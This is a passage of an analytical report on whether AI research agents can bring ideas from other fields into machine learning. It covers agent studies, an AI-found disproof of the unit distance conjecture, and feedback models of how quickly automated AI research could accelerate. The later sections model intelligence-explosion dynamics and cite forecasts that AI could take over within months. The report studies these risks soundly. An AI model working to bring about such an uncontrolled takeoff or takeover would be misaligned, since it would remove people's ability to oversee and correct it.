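The one large language model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had lower breadth (0.518) and a shorter distance (0.289) than any of the four small ones, which had 8 to 35 billion parameters. How the agents worked seems to have mattered more than model size. Agents that couldn't search the literature averaged a distance of only 0.265, while a design in which several agents discuss and revise a proposal reached 0.382, not far below the human figure.

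The comparison on distance is also a little unfair to the agents. The human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers, and researchers often cite a paper for a minor tool while studying something else. The agents were given all five, and a set of five papers on one subject strongly suggests that new ideas should stay on that subject.

Distance between subjects is a poor measure of whether an idea came from another field, because most researchers who borrow from other fields keep their question and change the method. Diffusion models, for example, apply ideas from thermodynamics to a question that machine learning researchers were already asking. By Tang and Yang's count, 90.4% of the AI ideas included a method that was absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% posed a new research question. The study doesn't trace where the new methods came from, so it doesn't show how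 many came from other fields.

### Giving up on ambitious ideas

An idea from another field also needs someone to keep working on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

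They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering almost without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' initial ones. But they tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treated the failures as final, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something else.

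The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a tiny sample. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way, so the problem was not limited to one model. Laboratories have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Nobody asked these agents to look for ideas in other fields. Still, an agent that drops a familiar idea after one weak test would probably drop an unfamiliar one at least as quickly, and an idea like diffusion took five years of work to become competitive.

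### The unit distance proof

In May 2026 an AI system made the kind of connection Patel had asked for. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had used tools from algebraic number theory to disprove the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. It was a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics. The company was testing it on a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had not directed it at this one in particular.

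The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found a way to get more pairs from a grid, and conjectured that nobody could do much better.

His method is easiest to follow with Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each one marks a point on a square grid, at a distance of √(a² + b²) from zero. Some distances occur more often than others:

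| Squared distance | Grid points at that distance from zero |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 |

Shrinking Erdős's grid by a factor of √1,105 gives every point far from the edge 32 neighbours exactly one unit away, which raises the number of pairs at that distance to about 16n. The number of neighbours doubles with each of the primes 5, 13 and 17, whose product is 1,105, because each one factors further in the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Each prime therefore offers a choice between two factors, and each combination of choices produces different neighbours.

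Unfortunately, each new prime is larger than the last, so the grid has to grow very quickly to make room for it. The number of pairs therefore grows only as

n^(1 + c / log log n)

where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases. Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement.

The model got more choices from the same primes by changing the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with other numbers, such as i or √5. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one member, so the field of numbers a + bi has degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one prime splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair gives a separate choice. With f = 10, one prime gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

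Members of these fields are still complex numbers, so each marks a point on the plane. The construction takes a limited set of them. As f increases, the number of points n grows no faster than A^f, while the average number of neighbours at distance one grows at least as fast as B^f, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. The average point therefore has at least n^δ neighbours, with

δ = log B / log A

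and the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ), up to a constant factor. Unlike Erdős's extra term, δ doesn't shrink, so the conjecture is false.

Larger fields usually bring complications that would cancel this gain. The proof limits them by using a class field tower, an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which the complications stay bounded. Number theorists have known since the 1960s that such towers exist. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that it can be 0.014. With that value, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02.

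### Why people had missed it

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians check and simplify the proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, writes that a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to work on the assumption that Erdős was wrong, believe that other number fields would help, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the right towers of number fields exist. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the mathematicians had considered it far-fetched to apply these tools to plane geometry.

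The obvious first attempt would also have discouraged mathematicians. Sawin explains that they would naturally choose one richer field and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's old result whichever field they choose, so they would see no sign that richer fields help. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and moved to fields of higher and higher degree. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, had thought of increasing the degree but found the prospect "very scary" because such attempts take a long time and often fail.

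This is good evidence that a model can persist with an unpromising link between fields. However, these fields were more closely related than psychology and machine learning. Erdős's construction already used number theory, and mathematicians had used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Bloom calls the new construction a natural, if highly non-trivial, generalisation of the old one.

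Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the model's main advantage was that it could spend time on the problem, using knowledge of both fields, while the people who knew number theory were working on other things. Several of the nine had hardly thought about the problem before, and Wood had never heard of it.

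An automated laboratory could use that advantage in machine learning too. Watkins came across dynamic programming in a small company library because he happened to be puzzled by a program for balancing a pole. A system that routinely checked every puzzling result against every field would depend less on luck.

### Other AI proofs from 2026

The May proof was soon useful elsewhere. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians solved other important problems with related techniques within days.

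There is much less evidence on whether the AI proofs that followed connected distant fields. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on subjects such as sphere packing, error-correcting codes and group theory, all from an unreleased version of its Astra model. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Aaronson writes that he believes two of them are connected to MIP*=RE, a theorem about quantum computing. One constructs a "non-sofic" group, and the other disproves a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. MIP*=RE had already linked quantum computing to that part of mathematics in 2020, so the AI may have used a connection that people had made.

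Other successes seem to have had different causes. In *Transformation*, a column on AI and mathematics, Kakaes reports that a researcher at Anthropic used Claude to find a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere, which mathematicians had sought since 1947. They had struggled partly because an influential 1996 paper wrongly declared it impossible. Kakaes also reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and says a long research programme made this possible. He doesn't mention a surprising link to another field in either case.

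One clear example of a cross-field proof is enough to answer Patel's original question, but it doesn't show how often models make such links. Companies also announce their successes more readily than their failures. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

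### Training models to look further

Some researchers have tried to teach models to make distant links. Sternlicht and Hope used CHIMERA for a simple version of this task. Their program receives a description of a problem and one idea from a real paper, then ranks thousands of other ideas by how well they would complete the combination. Training on earlier papers improved the median rank of the idea the paper actually used from 1,305 to 194. That idea appeared in the top ten 18% of the time, up from 6%.

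Most cases in this test probably don't link distant fields. About 81% of them were blends, and only a tenth of the blends in CHIMERA join different disciplines. If the same rates hold in the test set, roughly 18% of its cases crossed disciplines, so the program could have improved a great deal by getting better at familiar combinations. The test is also harsh, because it counts every good suggestion other than the paper's own as a miss. In a small study, five researchers found the program's suggestions almost as helpful as the real answers.

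*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, built by researchers at Meta and several universities, that divides the work between three agents. The first looks for a weakness shared by existing methods, the second searches for mechanisms that solved a similar difficulty elsewhere, and the third writes a full proposal. The agents search a database of papers from every subject on arXiv. In tests, they could use only papers from before 2026 and had to propose solutions to problems from 277 later machine learning papers.

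Another language model scored each proposal for how hard it would be to derive from earlier work in the same area. Claude Opus 4.8's proposals scored 17.0% in its ordinary research set-up and 54.9% inside IdeaScientist. GPT-5.4's rose from 19.9% to 47.7%. The models were the same in both set-ups, so they must already have had much of the knowledge needed for more distant proposals. This supports Gwern's and Hanson's view that nobody had been asking models to look for such proposals.

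A second experiment is more sobering. Liu and colleagues compared a version of the second agent that searched only its own field with one that searched others:

| Measure | Own field only | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty compared with the same field | 36.3% | 67.0% |
| Non-obviousness of the mechanism | 33.5% | 35.7% |

The second measure scored how much a proposal differed from solutions that a model had first worked out from closely related papers. Searching other fields made proposals look much newer but hardly less obvious. Apparently the agents often found a mechanism in another field that a good model could have reached from closely related work. Machine learning researchers had similarly arrived at the guess-and-check method in speculative decoding without citing processor design.

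IdeaScientist also uses a broad notion of another field. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a two-stage search that web search engines use to save time and that also suits recommendation systems. Web search and recommendation both belong to computing, so the example would not count as an import under the strict rule.

The third attempt trains a model to decide when to search distant fields. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) named their system after the loose, intuitive side of research. At each step, the model chooses whether to search the literature, simulate a debate or challenge an assumption, and how adventurous to be. The least adventurous search looks for background on the proposal itself, and the most adventurous looks in distant fields. Reinforcement learning rewards proposals that are new, feasible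 and relevant.

The team compared the proposals with reconstructed plans of research that the US National Science Foundation had funded. A judge model found an untrained 8-billion-parameter model's proposals more original in only 2.5% of cases. After training, this rose to 56.3%, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 68.7%. A version trained with the same reward but with only its randomness varied reached 19.8%, and a model that could only search and write reached 33.3%, so neither unpredictability nor searching was enough to produce the full gain. Much of the remaining gain came from the other two actions.

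The trained models did less well on expected usefulness. Another model, which predicts citations, ranked the larger version's proposals above the reconstructed human plans only 33.2% of the time. Kargupta and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both showed that models can learn to write proposals that seem more original, but neither group carried out any of the proposed research. Their results therefore don't show whether the ideas work, which is expensive to find out in machine learning.

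### From proofs to machine learning

Mathematics is unusually well suited to testing far-fetched ideas. A model can try a thousand unlikely connections, and one complete proof makes up for all the failures. Software such as Lean can check the proof regardless of why anyone tried the approach. OpenAI estimates that finding the ten August results used about $2,000 of computation at its public prices, not counting the problems the model failed to solve.

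A machine learning experiment gives a much less certain answer. If a new method does badly, the idea or the settings may be wrong, or the method may need a component that doesn't exist yet. The first diffusion models produced coloured blobs, and no proof checker could have shown their inventors that the idea was worth pursuing. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested concluded from a poor result on a weak test that the idea itself was wrong.

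A rough calculation gives a sense of the cost. Assume, as before, that one outside idea in 200 is useful and that each needs 50 training runs before anyone can judge it. If every run takes 85 chip-hours, as the small 2020 diffusion model did, and a chip-hour costs $2, then one useful idea costs

200 × 50 × 85 × $2 = $1.7 million

A large AI company could easily afford that. But if the idea only helps models that take a thousand times as much computation, the cost rises to $1.7 billion. Automated laboratories could test many outside ideas that help small models, but would have to be very selective about ideas that help only large ones. Better judgment would help as much as cheaper chips, since a system that raised the odds from one in 200 to one in 20 would cut the cost tenfold.

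Some ideas that machine learning has borrowed from other fields are closer to mathematics than others. The acceptance rule in speculative decoding comes with a short proof that the text will be no worse, and a programmer can measure the speed-up in an afternoon. The equation for running a diffusion process backwards is a theorem from control theory. A model that can connect number theory with geometry could plausibly find ideas like these. The gradually falling noise levels in Song and Ermon's method would be harder to find, because they came from watching simpler versions fail. If AI systems start bringing ideas from other fields into machine learning, the first will probably have a central part that somebody can prove or measure quickly.

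OpenAI expects the skills behind the unit distance proof to matter for "AI research itself". That is plausible for the skills of finding connections and working through a long argument. But the proof gives little evidence of the ability to judge noisy experiments, which most ideas brought in from other fields have also required.

### Looking for an import that others adopted

The most direct evidence would be a case where an AI system brought an idea from another field into machine learning and other developers then used it. There is no such case among the studies and systems described so far. Karpathy's agent borrowed from a machine learning contest, ASI-Arch's best designs rarely used its physics-inspired mechanisms, and IdeaScientist only produced proposals.

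This absence is only weak evidence that AI systems can't import useful ideas from other fields. The unit distance proof is from May 2026, and people usually take years to adopt a useful outside idea even when everything else it needs is available. Leading companies also keep many of their methods secret, so an idea that an AI system imported could already be in use without outsiders knowing.

Such a case would be harder to classify than a human one. The coding rule depends on whether the inventors knew the outside source, but a language model is trained on so much text that a resemblance noticed later and a real borrowing could look the same. Citations may not show which it was. Wood points out that the AI's paper on unit distances did not properly credit closely related earlier work, and that mathematicians would normally assume a human author who made this omission hadn't known about the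 work.

The model's written reasoning is more helpful. OpenAI published an abridged version for the unit distance proof, and Alon and colleagues quote the passage that suggests very complicated algebraic examples might break the conjecture and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Historians have nothing comparable for most human inventions, including dropout and the Transformer. Such records, if laboratories keep them, could show where an AI system's ideas came from more reliably than inventors' memories show where theirs did.

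## Working out the effect on takeoff speed

No AI system is known to have brought an idea from another field into machine learning that other developers then adopted. How much a lack of such imports would slow a takeoff depends on the strength of the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. If the loop is only just strong enough to make progress accelerate, losing a modest share of ideas could stop the acceleration. If the loop is much stronger or weaker than that, imports matter less.

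### The feedback model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple model of this loop in their March 2025 paper for Forethought. Let A be the level of AI software and I the cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has done on it so far. Then

A ∝ I^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Until now people have supplied the research. Once AI supplies it, a doubling of A also doubles the research done each month, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

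Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers double the software's efficiency, so that after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If those two later doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

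The general rule follows from the formula. Doubling A requires I to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as many researchers do this work, so

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last when r = 0.7, the same time when r = 1, and 63% as long when r = 3.

The sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), models the loop as less abrupt. Researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. The exponent in the rule becomes p(1/r − 1), with a middle estimate of 0.3 for p. Progress still accelerates only if r exceeds 1, but the pace changes more gradually. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 3% less time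 than the last, rather than 11% less.

### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimated r for several kinds of software. Its best data come from the chess program Stockfish, whose developers record how much they test and how much each change improves play. These data give an r of about 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The middle estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving program were all above 1, though none clearly. For comparison, estimates for the whole American economy are around 0.3.

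Eth and Davidson settled on a range of 0.5 to 2 for AI software with a fixed amount of hardware. The sequel uses 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. It reached that value by starting from image recognition and making a series of adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
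| Improvements after pretraining add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are educated guesses, and each changes r by a quarter or more. The final value is close to 1 partly by chance, so conclusions that depend on whether r is above or below 1 are fragile.

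### If automated researchers import nothing

Suppose imports supplied a share s of past software gains, measured in doublings. Each doubling of research then brought s·r doublings from imports and (1 − s)·r from machine learning's own ideas. If automated researchers find no imports, only their own ideas are left:

A ∝ I^((1−s)r)

Progress accelerates only if (1 − s)r is greater than 1, so s must be less than 1 − 1/r. For r = 1.2, the break-even share is about 17%. If imports supplied 25% of past gains, (1 − s)r is 0.9 and progress slows. At the top of Forethought's range, where r is 3.6, the break-even share is 72%. At the bottom, where r is 0.4, progress slows no matter how many ideas the system imports.

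This calculation assumes that gains from outside ideas and gains from ideas within machine learning multiply and do not depend on each other. The loss is larger if later ideas within machine learning build on outside ones, and smaller if researchers who would have adapted outside ideas do something else useful.

Forethought spreads its uncertainty about r evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. If the import share is 25% and automated research imports no ideas, r would have to start above 1.33 for progress to accelerate, and the chance of that is 45%. This 13-point drop is meaningful, but much smaller than one might expect from the r = 1.2 case, where losing imports turns acceleration into slowing.

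The effect on the first year is also less dramatic. Under Forethought's middle values, software doubles four times a year before full automation and eight times as fast just afterwards, with room for 11 more years of AI progress at recent rates. Putting these values into its formula with r = 1.2 gives about 35 software doublings in the first year. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so 35 doublings equal a little over four years of AI progress at recent rates. Removing a 25% import share lowers both the starting speed and r, which reduces the total to about 17 doublings, or roughly two years of progress.

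Even with r below 1, a takeoff that loses a quarter of its ideas could be twice as fast as recent progress for a year. Most of that speedup comes from the initial jump in the number and speed of researchers. Over several years, the gap between this takeoff and one that loses no ideas grows, because the one that loses none keeps its speed for longer.

Imported ideas account for between 0% and 6% of the measured efficiency gain in language models, depending on the counting rule, which is well below the 17% break-even point. Counting faster use of chips as well could raise the share to about 19%, but the additional imports came from computing, which automated machine learning researchers would know well. The larger worry is that the next stage of AI may need a founding idea like the artificial neuron. These measurements leave out such ideas, so they would understate the loss if one were needed.

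Imported ideas also matter less once AI improves chips as well as software. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate an r of about 4 for chip technology, before a further reduction for physical limits, and say that the r values of different feedback loops can be added. Losing 0.3 from the software loop's r would then hardly affect whether progress accelerates, but it would still affect when it does, because better chips have to be manufactured before anyone can use them.

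### If other fields keep supplying new ideas

Suppose automated researchers cannot find outside ideas that people have overlooked, but machine learning still gets new ones at the old human pace. Let g be the annual software growth from these imports. If cumulative research grows at a rate i, software grows at (1 − s)r × i from the field's own ideas, plus g from imports.

In the long run, software and cumulative research have to grow at the same rate. If research grew faster than the software that produces it, its growth would slow, and if software grew faster, research would speed up. Calling this shared growth rate a, we get

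a = (1 − s)r × a + g

a = g / (1 − (1 − s)r)

With r = 1.2 and s = 25%, the long-run rate is g/(1 − 0.9), or ten times g. Each imported improvement makes the automated researchers more productive, so they make further improvements of their own.

If software now doubles four times a year and a quarter of that comes from imports, g is one doubling a year. The long-run rate is then ten doublings a year, two and a half times today's pace. Automation might first raise the pace to about 25 doublings a year. In the simple model, with no crowding among researchers, the pace would then fall to about 14 after one year and 12 after two. AI would then improve quickly but steadily, at a speed set by progress in other fields.

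With r = 0.4, the same formula gives about a third of today's pace. With r = 3.6, progress never settles at a steady pace, because machine learning's own ideas are enough to keep it accelerating.

The main assumption is that AI does not speed up the other fields. If it did, and useful ideas came from them ten times as fast, the long-run rate would also rise tenfold. Mathematics may already be speeding up, since AI systems have begun to prove major results there. Fields that depend on slow experiments, such as neuroscience, will probably take longer.

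### If automated researchers can use what other fields have already published

Other fields have also built up a stock of ideas that nobody in machine learning has used. If automated researchers search this stock as productively as they search their own field, gains from both sources still grow with research effort, and r stays at 1.2. Progress then accelerates until the useful ideas run out.

How long the stock of unused ideas lasts depends on its size. The traced imports were adopted a median of about four years after machine learning had everything else it needed to use them, which suggests that the stock holds about four years' worth of imports at the old pace. A system working eight times as fast would use up eight years' worth each year while other fields added one, so the stock would last 4/7 of a year, or about seven months. After that, progress would slow towards the rate that new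 ideas can support.

That is probably too short. Imports waited about 30 years in all, mostly because machine learning lacked some part they needed. Automated research would produce such parts sooner, which would make more old ideas usable. If all 30 years' worth of ideas became usable, the stock would last more than four years. It may also contain good ideas that people would never have noticed. But researchers would presumably use the best ideas first, so later ones might add less.

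The three possibilities look like this for an import share of 25%:

| What automated researchers can use | r = 0.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only machine learning's own ideas | Slows (r becomes 0.3) | Slows (r becomes 0.9) | Accelerates (r becomes 2.7) |
| Those and newly published outside ideas | Slows to a third of today's pace | Settles at 2.5 times today's pace | Accelerates |
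| Those and the existing stock | Slows | Accelerates until the stock runs out | Accelerates |

Ideas from other fields decide the outcome only in the middle column. A January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, suggests what to look for in that case. It lists advances in statistics, neuroscience and mathematics that researchers could transfer to AI "with some effort". Examples include an algorithm that infers cause and effect from observations alone and a better understanding of how the brain assigns credit over long periods.

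The post presents these as possible discoveries that would make a fast takeoff more likely, not as existing evidence. It also describes any evidence of this kind as fairly weak, because current progress is a poor guide to how hard it will be to find more advanced ideas. In this report's terms, such a discovery would show that the stock of ideas is larger than expected, but not that an automated system could find and use them.

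A commenter objected that AI might soon develop theory that would take people 1,000 years, which would make the record of human progress uninformative. The post's author replied that early automated research may still resemble the work of a very large human workforce. The share of past advances that came from other fields is a better guide to that early period than to later ones.

### Outside contributions hidden in r

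Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that published estimates of r already include some help from outside. Researchers usually measure the effort behind language models by counting papers on language processing, or by adding up staff and compute at AI companies. Both measures leave out work done elsewhere. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

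Ho and Whitfill think this may make estimates of r too low. Universities have probably increased their staff and compute more slowly than AI companies have. Including universities would lower the measured growth in effort and so raise r, which is software progress divided by that growth.

That is correct if automation increases all of the effort, including the work done outside. But an AI company may automate only its own research, and then the bias runs the other way. Write the growth of software as

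software growth = a × (growth of company research) + b × (growth of outside research)

where a and b are the returns to each kind of research. Suppose that a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, and that company research doubled ten times while outside research doubled five times. Software then doubled 9 + 3 = 12 times. Someone who counts only company research will report an r of 12/10 = 1.2. The true value is 1.5 if automation speeds up both kinds of research and 0.9 if it speeds up only the company's.

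The published r is therefore too low for a world in which AI automates science in general and too high for a company that automates only its own research. Ideas from fields such as physics or psychology are a small part of the reason. Ideas from other companies, universities and branches of AI probably matter more, and an automated company could lose access to some of them if its rivals stopped publishing. It could also replace some of them, for example by assigning its own AI researchers to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also caution that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because nobody has tested them on very large models.

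They worry more about compute. They estimate from OpenAI's spending that compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third. If compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, they argue, every estimate of r should be divided by three, which puts them all below 1. Forethought gave labour a share of one half. Replacing that with one third would lower its r from 1.2 to 0.8, a bigger reduction than losing a 25% import share.

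Ho and Whitfill propose settling such questions with experiments, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. A laboratory could similarly test the effect of ideas from other fields by giving some of its AI researchers only machine learning papers and others the literature of every field.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on where innovation comes from

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argued about a more general version of this problem on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

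Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations made by different people in different places. Farming and industry spread through the world economy because people traded and copied one another's improvements. A project that tried to improve on its own would have to outdo the combined efforts of everyone else, who would go on sharing. Hanson also thought that an AI's ability would depend more on how much useful knowledge it had collected than on a few brilliant design features.

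Yudkowsky replied that the history of human innovation is a poor guide, because people have never been able to redesign their own brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would use each improvement to make the next. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change in how many further fissions each fission causes, on average, decides whether the reaction dies out or grows. He also pointed out that human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet people can do vastly more. Evolution apparently produced this difference through a fairly small number of changes, without any exchange of ideas.

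Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013. According to Field and colleagues, he defined an intelligence explosion in terms of the returns on investing intelligence in improving intelligence, which is close to what r measures. He drew his evidence from chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and Forethought quotes his conclusion that an explosion could last "months or years, or days or seconds". Forethought's own estimate, based on modern machine learning, is much more cautious, with about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 20% chance of more than ten.

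The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Most of the measured gain came from the Transformer, so a few large ideas can matter more than many small ones, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. But researchers in several organisations developed and published the ideas behind it, the kind of exchange Hanson described. Nearly all of that exchange was within machine learning and computing, though, so it gives little reason to think that a large automated laboratory would have to trade ideas with physicists.

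Hanson's later view that many links between distant fields remain to be found suggests a faster takeoff than his side of the debate does. If he is right, an AI that has read everything can use much of the world's scattered knowledge without trading for it. Scattered innovation can therefore help such an AI, even though it slows down a project that cannot use other people's work.

### Whether AI has to be used widely to keep improving

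A newer argument concerns experience rather than ideas. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI cannot become better than people at most things while it stays inside a data centre, because it needs real problems to practise on. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An isolated AI that improved itself against tests would get better at the tests, but nobody could tell whether it was also getting better at the work they were meant to measure.

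For most jobs, Reed says, the internet contains descriptions of the work but no record of someone doing it. Training on these descriptions is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better algorithms cannot make up for the missing data. Simulation might not help either, because some information, such as what customers will buy, appears only when people make real choices. He credits Herbie Bradley and Dwarkesh Patel with earlier versions of this view.

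Field and colleagues interviewed a researcher at a leading AI company who expected AI companies to gain more by selling their models to specialists than by trying to automate everything themselves, because these companies know far less about every other field than about AI.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to master every job within months of automating its own research, but a weaker one about the research itself. Reed accepts that programming is an exception, because programmers leave the finished work behind as text. Much of machine learning is programming and running experiments, and an AI company has a steady supply of real research problems. Automatic grading could still cause trouble, though. In Reed's example from programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test.

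Practical experience also differs from published ideas in how fast a system can acquire it. AI can read thirty years of physics in a short time, but it cannot collect thirty years of customers' reactions before they happen. If AI needs such experience, the long-run pace depends on how quickly people put AI to use.

### Forecasts in November 2026

Recent forecasts put a takeoff much sooner than most earlier ones did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow progress. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who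 expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

The AI Futures Project changed its view mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before. From this it calculates that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of its *AI 2027* scenario.

Others have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had stressed the need to deploy AI widely. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

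These forecasts treat imports only indirectly, if at all. The AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute it takes to automate programming. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways of doing this, based on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up it gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. None of these measures separates imported ideas from machine learning's own. Forethought's model has no separate term for imports either. Its two inputs are intellectual work and compute, and it leaves out the possibility that the current approach to AI stops producing gains soon after automation. Ho and Whitfill come closest to the subject with their argument about outside contributions.

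Leaving out ideas imported from other fields probably makes little difference to forecasts of when automated researchers will arrive. People still set much of the direction of AI research and can bring in outside ideas, so the speed-up that METR measured includes whatever they import. A company might also prefer automated researchers to human ones even if the automated ones never imported an idea, as long as they were fast enough at everything else.

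The omission matters more once people stop choosing research directions, because losing imports would then lower both the speed of progress and r. With Forethought's middle values and a 25% import share, the first year would produce roughly two years of progress instead of four. That would still be a fast takeoff, but people would have more time to respond.
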